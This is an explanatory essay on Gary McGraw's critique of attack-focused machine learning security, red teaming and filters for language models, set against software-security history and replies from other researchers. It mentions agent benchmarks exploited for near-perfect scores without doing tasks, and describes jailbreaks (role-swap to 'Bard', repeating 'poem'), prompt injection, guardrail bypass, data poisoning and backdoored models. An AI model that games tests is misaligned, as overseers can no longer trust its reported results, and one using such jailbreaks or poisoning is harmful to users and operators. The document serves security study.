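# Gary McGraw's criticism of attack-led machine learning security and AI red teaming

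## The software security history and the design method behind McGraw's argument

Machine learning security concerns how systems that learn from data can fail dangerously, with or without an attacker, and what engineers can do about it. Gary McGraw, a computer scientist who helped found the older field of software security, thinks machine learning security has started badly because researchers and companies collect attacks and block them one at a time instead of studying the design of the systems. He criticises academic work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, so that a model gives a wrong answer. He also criticises the way companies secure large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, by having people provoke bad behaviour and then putting filters around the model to stop it. Both criticisms are based on the history of ordinary software and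 on a method of reviewing designs that McGraw used on ordinary software for years before he applied it to machine learning.

McGraw earned a doctorate in computer science and cognitive science at Indiana University in 1995, under Douglas Hofstadter, with a thesis on how a program might perceive letters. He then joined Cigital, a software consultancy in Virginia, and later became its chief technology officer. He and John Viega wrote *Building Secure Software* (2001). In its first chapter, excerpted in InformIT's *Introduction to Software Security*, they treat security as risk management because nobody can prove that a moderately complex system is secure.

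In 2009 McGraw and two co-authors published the first Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a study of what companies do about software security, and he co-wrote every edition up to the ninth, in 2018. Black Duck (2026), which now publishes the study, released the sixteenth edition in February 2026. It covers 128 activities at more than 100 firms, and Black Duck says it describes practice without prescribing it. McGraw turned to machine learning in January 2019, when he and three associates created the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), according to The Parallax's *Freshly (un)retired, Gary McGraw takes on machine-learning security*. McGraw's 2026 vita lists him as chair of the technical advisory boards of IriusRisk, a threat-modelling firm (2020–2024), and CalypsoAI, an AI security firm (2023–2024).

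### Penetrate and patch

In the 1990s, companies tended to think about security after they had shipped the product. *Testing for security during development* (McGraw, 1997) describes this approach, called penetrate and patch. A "tiger team" of friendly attackers tries to break into the finished system, and when it succeeds, the company patches the particular hole the team used. McGraw wanted developers to examine security-critical code while they were still writing it, with techniques that engineers already used to make software safe.

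He and Viega later gave four reasons why the routine fails. Developers can patch only the problems they know about, and an attacker who finds a hole may tell nobody. Vendors under market pressure rush their patches, which then introduce new faults. A patch often treats the symptom and leaves the cause. Many patches are never installed on the machines that need them, because overworked administrators are reluctant to change a running system. McGraw (2002) added a cost argument, citing figures from the engineering company TRW that put the cost of fixing a defect at more than $10,000 late in a product's life and less than $1,500 during requirements, design or coding. Those figures come from one company and cover software defects of every kind, so they support early work in general more than any particular method.

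McGraw divides security defects into bugs, which are faults in the code, and flaws, which are faults in the design. A patch can miss the cause of a problem because correct code does not remove a flaw. In *Software Security* (2004), his example of a bug is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, and his example of a flaw is inconsistent error handling.

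The Windows Metafile vulnerability, which came a little later, was a better illustration. Microsoft had designed this image format in the late 1980s to let picture files contain code that ran when a computer opened the picture. Attackers used the feature to install malicious software, on at least a million machines by some experts' estimate. The code did what its designers intended, so a search for coding errors would have found nothing. McGraw put design flaws at "about half", "roughly 50 percent" or "at least 50 percent" of all security defects, depending on the article, which suggests a rule of thumb more than a count.

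McGraw did not oppose attacking systems. In 2004 he and Greg Hoglund published *Exploiting Software: How to Break Code*, which catalogued 48 attack patterns. *Authors provide black-hat insights into security* (Waters, 2004) compared it with the earlier book, which had a white hat on its cover. The way McGraw taught attack already involved studying a system's design. In the Computerworld interview *Quality software means more secure software*, he explained that one breaks a system by working out what its designer assumed and then making that assumption false.

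The same year he co-edited a special issue of a security magazine on the subject, with an introduction titled *Why Attacking Systems Is a Good Idea* (Arce and McGraw, 2004). Arce and McGraw consider attack-based testing a critical part of building a secure system. But they scorn the "feel-good exercise" in which a team finds a few easy problems, fixes them and declares the system improved. They also scorn the packaged tests that vendors sell, which they call "badness-ometers". Such a test can show that a program is a disaster, but its best possible result is "unknown", because a program that passes every test may still be broken. They want red teaming to start from an analysis of risk. McGraw took the same view of penetration testing, the practice of hiring people to attack a system in order to find its weaknesses. He granted that it has one real advantage, because it probes a system where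 it actually runs, with its firewalls in place. But he wanted the testers to know the architecture first and to aim at its riskiest parts.

### From web servers to machine learning

The analysis McGraw had in mind is architectural risk analysis (ARA), a review of a system's design that lists its parts, how they interact and what could go wrong in each, before anyone considers a particular attack. In *Architectural Risk Analysis*, a chapter of his 2006 book, he insists that nobody finds design defects by staring at code. The analyst starts with a whiteboard drawing of boxes and arrows, then asks what threatens each part, what weaknesses it might have, how likely an attack is to succeed, what damage would result and which countermeasures are feasible.

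An ordering website might have four tiers: the customer's computer, a web server, an application server and a database. Encryption protects the customer's password on its way to the web server. A diagram of the system shows that the encrypted connection ends there, although the password may have to travel further. Even if every line of code is correct, an eavesdropper between the web server and the application server might still read the password.

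The analyst also has to rank what turns up. One classic formula expresses a risk as an annualised loss expectancy:

ALE = SLE × ARO

Here SLE is the loss from a single event and ARO is the number of such events expected in a year. If an unauthorised share trade costs $150 to reverse and happens 100 times a year, the ALE is $15,000, which a large trading firm may reasonably decide to accept. McGraw regarded such figures as a rough guide, but analysts still need some way to rank risks so they can choose which to address.

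McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) applied the method to machine learning in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*. Because machine learning systems vary widely, they diagrammed a generic one, reasoning that its risks would almost certainly apply to any specific system. The diagram has nine components, some of which are processes and others collections of things, with arrows for the flow of information. To show how it fits a real product, they mapped it to the neural network system behind Google Translate. The table shows their mapping alongside the number of risks per component, which McGraw (2021) gave in the talk *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*.

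| Component | In Google's translation system | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Raw data in the world | Google's internal datasets, with text from sources such as Wikipedia and news sites | 13 |
| 2. Dataset assembly | Pairing sentences in two languages and splitting words into smaller pieces | 8 |
| 3. Datasets | A training set and a test set | 7 |
| 4. Learning algorithm | An encoder network, an attention module and a decoder network | 11 |
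| 5. Evaluation | Training until the system scores consistently on BLEU, an automatic measure of translation quality | 7 |
| 6. Inputs | Sentences in the source language | 5 |
| 7. Model | Configuration settings and millions of learned parameters | 5 |
| 8. Inference algorithm | The system as people reach it through Google Translate | 5 |
| 9. Outputs | Sentences in the target language | 7 |
| System as a whole | Outside the mapping | 10 |

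The analysis identifies 78 risks in total. It covers what could go wrong in each component, whether or not anybody intends it. For raw data, the questions include whether an attacker could tamper with the source, what happens if the data drift or disappear, and who has access to the store. For evaluation, one question is whether the test data resemble the data the system will receive in use.

Data get the most attention because McGraw attributes 60 percent or more of a machine learning system's security risk to its datasets, as he wrote in Dark Reading's *Expert Insights*. For the same reason, he starts with the design and leaves code review for later. He offers the percentage as his own view, without a calculation. The report also ranks a top ten and puts adversarial examples first, although its authors think the topic gets too much attention.

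Data poisoning, second in that top ten, involves an attacker. Suppose somebody edits matching Wikipedia articles in two languages so that a harmless phrase in one corresponds to an insult in the other. Dataset assembly pairs the sentences, and the learning algorithm treats the pair like any other training example. Evaluation could easily miss the error, since a BLEU score summarizes a whole test set and one bad phrase barely changes it. The model has now learned the mistranslation, and a user finds it in the output, several stages after the edit that caused it.

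McGraw and colleagues want engineers to ask what fraction of the training data an attacker can control, and to what extent. Their safeguards include protecting the sources, checking the data for outliers and keeping datasets under version control. They concede that access controls are not really feasible for public data, where this attack begins.

Looping can happen without an attacker. People put Google Translate's output on web pages, and if Google later collects those pages as raw data, the system trains on its own translations, mistakes included. A filter that looks for hostile inputs would not catch this. The authors say it happened to Google Translate in its early days, though they call it a rumour in one passage and a fact in another. They recommend looking for loops in the data and avoiding them, but warn that loops can form unnoticed when the sources and the outputs are both public.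 In his slides, McGraw cites risks of this sort as the reason for the name "machine learning security", because the usual name, "adversarial machine learning", implies an attacker.

The ten system-wide risks appear only when several components are considered together, or with the larger product around them. A company that builds machine translation into a bigger product may trust the output too much and stop checking it, so that nobody notices an attack. Errors can also spread when a later decision uses a wrong translation as its input. The authors offer no controls for these ten risks, and the controls elsewhere are uneven. The trained model has only one, which is to watch the output you provide.

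The second half of the report is about ten design principles, which Viega and McGraw had already adapted for ordinary software from 1970s work by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. They are to secure the weakest link, practise defence in depth, fail securely, grant the least privilege, compartmentalise, keep it simple, promote privacy, remember that hiding secrets is hard, be reluctant to trust, and use community resources. Some are harder to follow in machine learning. Failing securely, for example, is difficult because a classifier that reports low confidence in its answer gives users useful information, but an attacker can use the same score to work out which changes to an input will fool it. The principles also conflict with each other, since every extra layer of defence makes a system less simple. McGraw and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that following all ten does not guarantee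 security.

### Shostack's review and the missing question

Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling, reviewed the analysis in February 2020 in *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog. Threat modelling is the practice of working out from a system's design what could go wrong with it, which sounds much like ARA. Shostack had discussed the terms with McGraw and saw little value in arguing over them. He fitted the report into his own framework of four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good job? The drawing of nine components answers the first question, the 78 risks the second and the controls the third.

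He welcomed the report as an important step, but he found the list awkward to use. Some entries overlap: he could not tell which problems belonged under data confidentiality and which under data storage. Others are different kinds of thing, since an attacker can exploit a text encoding, whereas a legal problem is the effect of something having gone wrong already. Looping bears him out, because the same hazard appears under raw data, under inputs and under outputs. (Shostack slipped on one point himself, counting the ten system-wide risks as a separate list when they are part of the 78.)

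He compared the list with STRIDE, Microsoft's mnemonic for six types of threat, such as spoofing and tampering, and judged BIML's to be more like a library than a checklist. He called the report "an analysis, rather than an analytic tool", though he thought somebody could build a tool from its core. An earlier post on Shostack + Friends Blog, about Microsoft's work on the same problem, had left open which form of analysis is best, and for whom. *STRIDE-AI: An Approach to Identifying Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning Assets*, a later threat-modelling paper, lists the report among the few related studies.

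The report addresses all of Shostack's questions except the fourth. McGraw and colleagues believe that engineers who consider the 78 risks can build a more secure system, and they may well be right, but they report no trial in which anyone did. They also don't estimate how likely each risk is or what it would cost. SLE and ARO depend on a particular business, and the report analyzes a generic system, so whoever uses the list has to make those estimates. BSIMM can't show whether the approach works either, because a practice can be common among large firms without preventing much. Shostack pointed out that one can at least test how well the document works for its intended readers. A more demanding test would give it to some teams and not to others, then compare the harm to their systems. Without such evidence, a team that has worked through all 78 risks knows more about its system but has no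 better grounds for declaring it secure than the red teams that Arce and McGraw mocked in 2004.

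## McGraw's case against a field centred on adversarial examples, and the replies

McGraw likes to describe an adversarial example involving stop signs. He told The Parallax in June 2019 that a researcher at the University of Michigan had put tape on stop signs in just the right way to make a self-driving car's machine learning system mistake them for 45 mph speed limit signs. A human driver would still have recognised them as stop signs.

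The part of the system that reads the sign is a classifier. It receives the camera's picture as a long list of numbers, x, and returns a label, f(x), which ought to match the correct label, y. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, give the usual definition of an attack. The attacker wants an altered picture, A(x), that meets two conditions:

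‖A(x) − x‖ ≤ ε and f(A(x)) ≠ y

The first condition keeps the change to the picture below a small limit, ε. The second requires the classifier to get the altered picture wrong. Attackers can find such a change with an algorithm that tries small changes and keeps those that push the classifier towards a wrong answer. This is easiest with a copy of the model, but some attacks need only the ability to send inputs and see the answers. Tape on a road sign fits the definition only loosely, since anyone can see it, but it too can change the classifier's answer without changing how a person reads the sign.

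In August 2019 McGraw and three BIML colleagues offered an explanation for adversarial examples in the magazine *Computer*. Engineers normally test a classifier on examples held back from the collection that supplied its training data. A good score doesn't guarantee that the classifier will work on pictures unlike those, which are the kind attackers look for. The four also suspected that classifiers store irrelevant detail, such as low-level noise, mixed up with the detail that matters, so that a little noise can change the classifier's answer from "stop sign" to "speed limit".

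### What McGraw objects to

The *Computer* article is mild about other researchers. It says most earlier work either attacked running systems or dealt with operational security, and it encourages both. McGraw was blunter with The Parallax. He called the papers on adversarial attacks important, but said they did not go on to address design, meaning how to fix the systems or whether they can be fixed.

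In BIML's January 2020 report, McGraw and colleagues complained that adversarial examples get so much attention that they "swamp out all other risks in most people's imagination". They compared press coverage of "spectacular theoretical attacks" on machine learning with the breathless coverage of software exploits in the 1990s, and wanted the field to move beyond the "attack of the day".

They don't count papers or news stories to support this. The *Computer* article describes attacks through a model's input as by far the most common kind in the literature, again without a count. The claim is plausible, but McGraw tends to conflate what people imagine with what researchers study.

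Yet these attacks come first in the report's own top ten, which describes them as "very much real". McGraw repeated both the ranking and the complaint in his slides in July 2023. The two are consistent, since the largest of ten risks can still get more than its share of attention. But if these attacks are the largest risk, researchers' focus on them is easier to justify than McGraw's tone suggests, and he has to show that the other nine risks are neglected.

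A search for attacks would probably miss some of the risks on the list. The seventh to ninth are results that nobody can reproduce, models that memorise their training data, and encodings that let a model solve the wrong problem. As an example of the last, McGraw and colleagues imagine a classifier for cats and dogs whose dog pictures are all high-resolution stock photos, while its cat pictures come mostly from Facebook memes. If the training data include technical details recorded by the camera, the model may learn to sort pictures by those details and ignore the animals. Nobody has attacked the model, so a search for attacks could easily miss the problem.

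His point about fixes is harder to defend, because it applies to BIML as well. McGraw and colleagues offer no specific control for adversarial examples. Their nearest advice is indirect, that better internal representations may remove some of a model's blind spots and that several sensors of different kinds are harder to fool than one. The *Computer* article more specifically suggests scoring each input by how typical it is of the training data, and removing irrelevant variation before the input reaches the model. Both are design changes of the sort McGraw wants, but the article does not test either against an attacker.

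### Papernot, NIST and the name of the field

McGraw criticises one researcher by name, Nicolas Papernot, who applied Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles to machine learning in 2018. McGraw and colleagues call his paper seminal and follow him in using the principles. They object that Papernot takes an operational view, which focuses on protecting an existing system and keeping its data intact, whereas they want to influence the system while engineers are designing it. They wrote in 2019 that he did not go far enough into design for their purposes, and in 2020 that his work "only begins to scratch the surface".

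McGraw was ruder about people who work on deep neural networks in general. He told USENIX, the computing association, that they were "completely clueless" about security when BIML began reading their papers, and that they still are. The remark would be unfair as a description of attack researchers, and it would contradict BIML's own praise of Papernot. It makes more sense as a description of the people who build the networks.

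BIML also made its own catalogue of attacks. McGraw and his co-authors sorted them into six categories, based on whether the attacker changes the system's behaviour or extracts a secret from it, and on which part of the system is the target.

| Target | Manipulation | Extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Input | An adversarial example, such as the altered stop sign | Working out a patient's medical details from the drug dose a model recommends |
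| Training data | Publishing bogus data to mislead a financial forecasting model | Recovering details of the data that trained a model |
| Model | Publishing a model with hidden behaviour for others to build on | Copying a company's private model |

At about the same time, NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft of *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019) for public comment. It classified attacks by their target, their technique and how much the attacker knows, and also covered defences and consequences. McGraw and colleagues found the draft a helpful guide to the literature but thought their own scheme was simpler and better suited to practitioners, because it shows where and how an attacker compromises the system. That claim about ease of use is reasonable, but BIML's six categories contain only attacks, and an engineer has to look for remedies in the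 separate list of 78 risks.

BIML's report cites published work on all six categories, which also counts against the idea that researchers care only about adversarial examples. Researchers got to one of the six before McGraw did. He told The Parallax that BIML had thought of a new attack, in which somebody releases an open-source system that does its job well but also does something unexpected. But in his 2023 slides, he cites *BadNets*, a 2017 paper on vulnerabilities in the supply of machine learning models, for this kind of risk.

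McGraw's objection to the name "adversarial machine learning" is stronger, since cases like the cats and dogs involve no adversary. On the Silver Bullet Security Podcast in March 2026, McGraw said he likes "machine learning security" because it puts the focus on engineering and building. His guest Gadi Evron, who runs an AI security company, replied that experts would approve of the term but that McGraw would lose most of the people who need help, because they know the subject as AI. Evron expected the vocabulary to converge in time. His reply was about reaching an audience and did not address McGraw's argument about attackers.

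NIST has kept the older name. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), its current taxonomy, aims to give people who write standards and practice guides a common language. Its keywords include evasion (attacks with adversarial examples), data poisoning, privacy breaches, abuse and mitigation. The field's official vocabulary is therefore much broader than McGraw's complaint about attention might suggest, though each threat among those keywords involves an attacker.

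McGraw and the leading attack researchers seem never to have debated any of this at length in public, so the defence of their work has to come from people who were not answering him.

### What attacks can teach a designer

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, gives one such defence in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*. The essay appeared in *Computer* in May 2020, nine months after McGraw's article, and Schneier reposted it in 2023. He does not want researchers to stop inventing attacks, because attacks show how the systems work.

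For example, a high test score shows that a classifier can tell road signs apart, but not which features it uses. When a few strips of tape on a stop sign change the classifier's answer, engineers learn that it was relying on something no driver would. Raff and colleagues, citing 2019 work by Ilyas and colleagues, write that ordinary models generally pick up correlations that improve their accuracy but are brittle, and that attackers exploit those correlations.

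McGraw has benefited from this research himself. He and his co-authors argued in *Computer* that models mix noise with meaning, and they cited well-known attacks as evidence, including one that made a classifier mistake a turtle for a rifle. Their two proposals for better design follow from that diagnosis. An engineer may not learn what to build from a catalogue of attacks, but BIML would have known much less about what was wrong without them.

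Attackers also find out which defences fail. Schneier notes that they regularly break new defences soon after publication. He compares this to cryptography in the 1990s, when researchers broke ciphers that everyone had thought secure and designers used the results to make better ones. McGraw's old complaint about packaged security tests was that passing one proves little. A failure is much stronger evidence, and it gives engineers reason to stop trusting the defence.

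It is much less certain that machine learning will follow cryptography. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a decade of work has brought slow progress even on small changes to images. It argues that with large language models the problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate, and that another decade may achieve little. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, two of the best-known attack researchers, are among the co-authors, so this is a serious admission from inside the field. The paper supports McGraw's doubt that the systems can be fixed, but it gives less support to his remedy, because someone reviewing a design also needs to know what would count as a failure and how to tell whether a control has prevented it.

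### Cheaper ways in, and cheaper defences

Schneier shares McGraw's worry that clever attacks distract people, but for a different reason. An attacker who wants a car to misread stop signs could break into its computer and swap the labels "stop" and "45 mph". This is far easier than working out where to put stickers, and it would work even if no sticker could fool the classifier. Similarly, a thief who wants a company's model can copy the file instead of reconstructing the model from its answers to carefully chosen queries. Schneier expects most attacks on machine learning systems to come through the ordinary software around the model, as most attacks on encryption do.

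McGraw and Schneier both think attention is in the wrong place, but they disagree about where it should go. McGraw thinks most of the risk lies in the data. Schneier argues mainly by analogy and acknowledges its limits. He calls machine learning "a sloppy misunderstood mess" next to cryptography. Adversarial inputs also have advantages for attackers, who use the system as its owner intended and so run less risk than if they broke into the network. The method might also scale better than breaking into computers one at a time. According to Schneier, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla had all faced such attacks on working products in the previous three years, though he did not expect that to continue.

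Raff and colleagues ask whether protection is worth the money. A robust model is one that attackers cannot easily fool. It usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and training it can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. They set the training cost aside at first and compare mistakes. Suppose the ordinary model has accuracy A, attacks make up a fraction p of its inputs, and the robust model gives up z in accuracy. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust one does no worse on attacks than on anything else. If all mistakes cost the same, the two models break even when

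z = A × p

If an ordinary model is 95 percent accurate and attacks make up 1 percent of inputs, z is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model is worth having only if it is at least 94.05 percent accurate. The cost of training makes it even harder to justify. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build a robust model.

Raff and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary mistake. A bank may recover some of the money from a bad loan it approved by mistake, but not money that a fraudster has moved to a country that won't cooperate. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, then by their equation the robust model's accuracy can fall to about 86 percent before the model costs more than it saves, again leaving out training costs. A fraud detector might well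 justify the expense, but a model that staff use internally probably would not. Raff and colleagues therefore want companies to judge each combination of attack and attacker's knowledge separately, which is close to what McGraw means by analysing risk.

Raff and colleagues also recommend defences that don't change the model, such as cryptographic signatures, which can reduce the risk of tampering with training data. They reviewed earlier surveys of adversarial machine learning and found that these broadly ignored the design of the larger system. This finding is better evidence for McGraw's complaint than anything BIML offered in 2020. They believed they were the first to discuss how to quantify the risk from an organisational and design perspective, and their review of related work does not mention BIML's report.

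## McGraw's case against relying on red teaming and filters for language models

McGraw extended his complaint to large language models, but there he criticised what companies and officials conclude from tests rather than what researchers study. AI red teaming means acting as an adversary to probe a model, or a product built on one, for harmful or insecure behaviour. He attacked it most fully in McGraw and Farrow's *Interview with Gary McGraw*, published on the USENIX website in March 2024. He called red teaming a model to see whether it is safe "a crock of shit", and asked his interviewer, Rik Farrow, to print that.

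McGraw doesn't object to the attacks themselves. He told Farrow that anyone who hasn't played with an LLM's prompts isn't living, and gave two examples. In one, ChatGPT refuses to talk like a pirate but complies when told to pretend to be Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. In the other, the user enters the word "poem" a thousand times, which McGraw said strips away the training that taught the model how to behave.

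McGraw said such tricks are fun but very much like penetration testing, and "You cannot pen test your way to security." He did not argue the point at length because he thinks security engineers settled it years ago. His reasoning is the same as in his old case against penetrate and patch. A team finds some of the prompts that make a model misbehave and the company blocks those, but the prompts the team did not think of still work. If the team finds nothing, the company learns only that this team found nothing in the time it had.

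McGraw objects to red teaming as a way of showing that a model is safe. His tone suggests a broader objection, and he did not repeat to Farrow what he had said in 2004, that attack-based testing is a critical part of building a secure system. A reader could therefore think he wants companies to stop red teaming.

His anger was partly about an exercise at DEF CON, the hacker convention, where in 2023 hackers attacked language models with White House support. He wondered whether officials could describe this as AI security with a straight face or just did not know how the technology works, and decided they probably did not know. In Decipher's *For AI Risk, 'The Real Answer Has to be Regulation'*, he said many people in government think "we can red team or pen test our way out of this", and called it the dumbest thing he had ever heard. But he names no official who said the exercise would make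 the models secure. A public exercise can turn up faults without certifying anything, so his objection works only against people who treat the result as a certificate. (Hackers later used similar language about AI security testing, to judge by Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'*.)

He also accused NIST of "piling up the attacks" in the belief that one can declare a new system secure if none of them works on it. That would be bad practice, because a company can prepare its model for every attack on a published list, and the model's score is then little evidence of how it would handle other attacks. But he is unfair to NIST. Six weeks earlier, Apostol Vassilev, a co-author of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, had said in Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024) that practically all existing defences were "limited and incomplete". Someone who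 believes that is unlikely to declare a system secure because the known attacks failed.

### What a clean test leaves open

McGraw gives no figures, but two short calculations, neither of them his, illustrate the problem. Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 1,000 prompts, picked at random from those that people might send, and gets no harmful answers. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^1000. By the usual standard of 95 percent confidence, the tester can rule out any failure rate that would make a clean run less than 5 percent likely. The limit is where

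(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

The true rate could still be about 0.3 percent, or 3,000 failures per million prompts. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the tester would need about three million prompts in a row without a failure.

The other calculation concerns a prompt filter, which checks what users send before it reaches the model. If the filter stops 99 percent of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99^n, or about 10 percent for ten attempts, 63 percent for 100 and 99.3 percent for 500.

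Real attackers choose their prompts deliberately. Suppose an odd phrase always defeats the model but appears only once in ten million ordinary prompts. A random test of 1,000 prompts will miss it 99.99 percent of the time, but an attacker who has read about it will succeed on the first try. The thousand "poems" are a prompt of this kind, since hardly anyone would type them by accident. Attackers also build on what has worked before. In *AI needs wizards*, davekasten advises attackers to start by asking for what they want, which works surprisingly often, and then to try the basic tricks a programmer would have used in 1995.

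Actual results may differ from the 99.3 percent figure, however. All 500 attempts may fail if they are versions of an idea that the filter recognises, and an attacker who finds a gap can use it repeatedly. A random test that finds no bad answers is still useful if the prompts resemble real use, because it gives the company an upper limit on how often ordinary customers will get a bad answer. Even then, a prompt that passed today may fail tomorrow because, as McGraw pointed out in Decipher's *Q&A*, the same model can answer the same prompt differently.

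Along with this argument, McGraw told Farrow that LLMs do not understand, reason or think, and only predict which words come next. That claim is out of date, since in 2026 AI systems wrote proofs that settled mathematical problems which had been open for decades.

McGraw's argument about testing still holds, because it does not depend on how a model produces its answers. It requires only that there are far more possible prompts than anyone can try, and that attackers choose theirs. Both were also true of input to web servers in the 1990s, which could not reason. The claim that LLMs only predict words matters more to McGraw's views on where people should use them. Farrow asked why anyone would use a word predictor for medicine, and McGraw agreed with him, but they would now need a different reason to object to that use.

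### Prompts, filters and guardrails

McGraw has said much less about filters than about red teaming. His clearest remark is about prompt engineering, which here means the instructions a company gives its model to try to control its behavior. He told Farrow it was "silly talk" to think anyone could achieve security that way.

McGraw explained why by describing how companies build an LLM. They first train a network on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, then fine-tune it using people's judgements of what makes a good answer. Prompt engineering comes last, and McGraw called it a kind of learning that makes no deep adjustments to the network. A company that relies on instructions is therefore relying on the stage that changes the network least, and a user's prompt acts on the model in much the same way.

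That explanation does not cover guardrails, the filters or classifiers that companies put around a model. A guardrail is outside the network, so a prompt that undoes the model's training may still fail to get past it. In Dark Reading's article about BIML's work, Vassilev, not McGraw, says guardrails are easy to circumvent. He thought malicious prompts could eventually bypass any set of rules.

McGraw told Decipher that "Prompt injection is not the answer". Prompt injection is an attack in which an LLM treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction, so he presumably meant that testing with such attacks is not the answer. He is also willing to constrain a model. When Decipher asked how security teams might use AI, he suggested configuration work under guidelines that are "really really tight".

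McGraw's distinction between bugs and flaws suggests a criticism of guardrails, since a filter around a model doesn't change the model itself. But he does not reject them altogether. A designer who expects the model to fail may still want a filter as one layer of defence, and layered defence is one of the ten principles in BIML's first report.

### Opening the black box

McGraw's alternative is another architectural risk analysis. He wrote *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* with Harold Figueroa, Katie McMahon and Richie Bonett, and BIML published it on 24 January 2024. They adapted their earlier list of 78 risks to LLMs, ended up with 81, and marked ten as the most important. They meant the list as a baseline for engineers, who would still have to study the design of their own system.

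Of the 81, 23 are black-box risks, which only the company that built the foundation model can see or manage. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other companies build products on. In BIML's diagram of machine learning, four of the nine components are hidden from a customer who rents a foundation model: dataset assembly, the datasets, the learning algorithm and evaluation. The vendor has chosen the training data, decided how to divide them up and judged when the model was good enough. McGraw told Decipher that the customer goes along with whatever risk decisions the vendor made. A red team that works only with prompts and answers cannot inspect those decisions either. TechTarget's *Security, bias risks inherent in GenAI black box models* reports that McGraw does not exempt open models. That makes sense, because a company can publish a model's parameters without publishing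 the data that shaped them.

In BIML's *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models* (2024), a press release for the report, McGraw named recursive pollution and data debt as the two biggest risks. Both build up in training data that customers cannot inspect.

In recursive pollution, each new LLM learns from mistakes that earlier ones left on the web, which is the Google Translate looping problem on a larger scale. McGraw compares this to feedback from a guitar held too close to its amplifier. He told Decipher that the process also does damage beyond errors. If the training data is pictured as a bell curve, each round of training strengthens the middle and trims the tails, where he places the subtleties that medical experts argue about. A red team might notice a wrong answer, but it could not tell from the answer alone whether the error came from an earlier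 model. McGraw told Farrow that any collection of web data made after 2021 is "pretty suspect", though he did not estimate how much of it was polluted.

A company takes on data debt when it trains a model on more text than it can check. The text includes errors, nonsense and deliberate poison, much of which is difficult or impossible to remove. McGraw's own figures show how little outsiders know about these models. He told Decipher that current LLMs had 1.7 trillion connections and learned from 14 trillion examples, while the USENIX interview gives 1.4 trillion as both the number of parameters in GPT-4 and the amount of data used to train it. OpenAI had stopped publishing such details, and McGraw said he got his numbers by "fishing around a lot".

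For each of the 23 risks, the report suggests how regulators could manage the risk or at least see inside the black box. McGraw has in mind something like a food label, listing what went into the model and how the company fine-tuned it. A buyer could then ask why the training data included Reddit or 4chan. He and his co-authors also want the companies that build foundation models to be accountable for the risks. Dark Reading quotes them as calling it "folly" to regulate how people use LLMs without controlling the models' design. McGraw described the 23 risks as "screaming out for regulation" in the abstract of a keynote for the NDSS security symposium.

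Labelling a model's data sources would give customers information they can't get by prompting, but McGraw admits that labels have limits. When Farrow asked about them, McGraw said they would give some idea of what the machine had become but would not explain how it works. He also doesn't know what "clean" data would mean, or how small a dataset can get before a model stops being useful. Outsiders can hardly find out by experiment, because comparing two training sets would mean building two LLMs, which he said would cost more than $100 million. So it remains unproven that opening up models would make them more secure, though it would at least let other people look for problems the vendor had missed or ignored.

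### No Security Meter for AI

In May 2026 McGraw and the same three co-authors turned from red teams to benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to score and compare models. BIML's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) mainly argues that no score can show a buyer how secure an AI system is. McGraw and his co-authors compare the field to software security in 1998, when the industry concentrated on buffer overflows and penetration testing. They say most security people in 2026 are still talking about prompt injection and AI red teaming.

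They also distinguish a model that performs well on security tasks from a secure model. A model might be excellent at finding faults in code and still follow a malicious instruction hidden in a file it is reading. Testing how well it finds faults would not reveal that problem. They regard security as a property of a whole system, so the same model might be fairly safe in a product that only summarises public documents and dangerous in one that can send money.

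BIML cites research from the University of California, Berkeley, as evidence that benchmarks mislead. The researchers studied benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software. They found that eight of the most prominent ones could be exploited to get near-perfect scores without completing a single task.

The result is damaging, but BIML overstates it by saying that benchmarks "don't actually work" for measuring what AI can do. Scores can be faked, but this does not mean that developers or their models faked the scores they reported. A benchmark can still be informative if someone checks how the agent got its answers. The result is also about ability in general, so BIML needs its separate argument about whole systems to reach a conclusion about security.

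Other researchers have reached a similar view of security tests. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), which grew out of a workshop that April, identifies three classes of weakness in the benchmarks for security agents and concludes that they "are not yet secure". The paper proposes repairing the benchmarks with tests that change as threats change and with joint evaluation of attack and defence. BIML, by contrast, expects that there will be no security meter "no matter what we do".

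BIML instead recommends cleaning up "WHAT piles" and adopting good assurance processes. "WHAT" is McGraw's word for training data. In a 2022 talk, McGraw explained that an ordinary program specifies how to do a task, such as finding a triangle by looking for three intersecting lines. In machine learning, the engineer supplies a pile of triangles and hopes the model works out a reasonable method. Cleaning the pile means removing errors and poisoned data before training, which is the remedy for data debt. But a company that rents a foundation model cannot clean data it has never seen, so most users again depend on the vendor or a regulator to act on this advice.

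Assurance processes are the checks a company makes while building and running a system, such as recording where data came from and reviewing the design for risks. BIML cites ordinary software as a precedent. Security engineers began with penetration testing from the outside, then examined code and designs, and ended up with process-based standards such as BSIMM. BIML thinks a similar move will "probably" work for AI. Schneier (2026), in *On AI Security*, called the paper a "good report". McGraw (2026), *No Security Meter for AI*, the abstract of his November talk for Purdue University, repeats the paper's summary.

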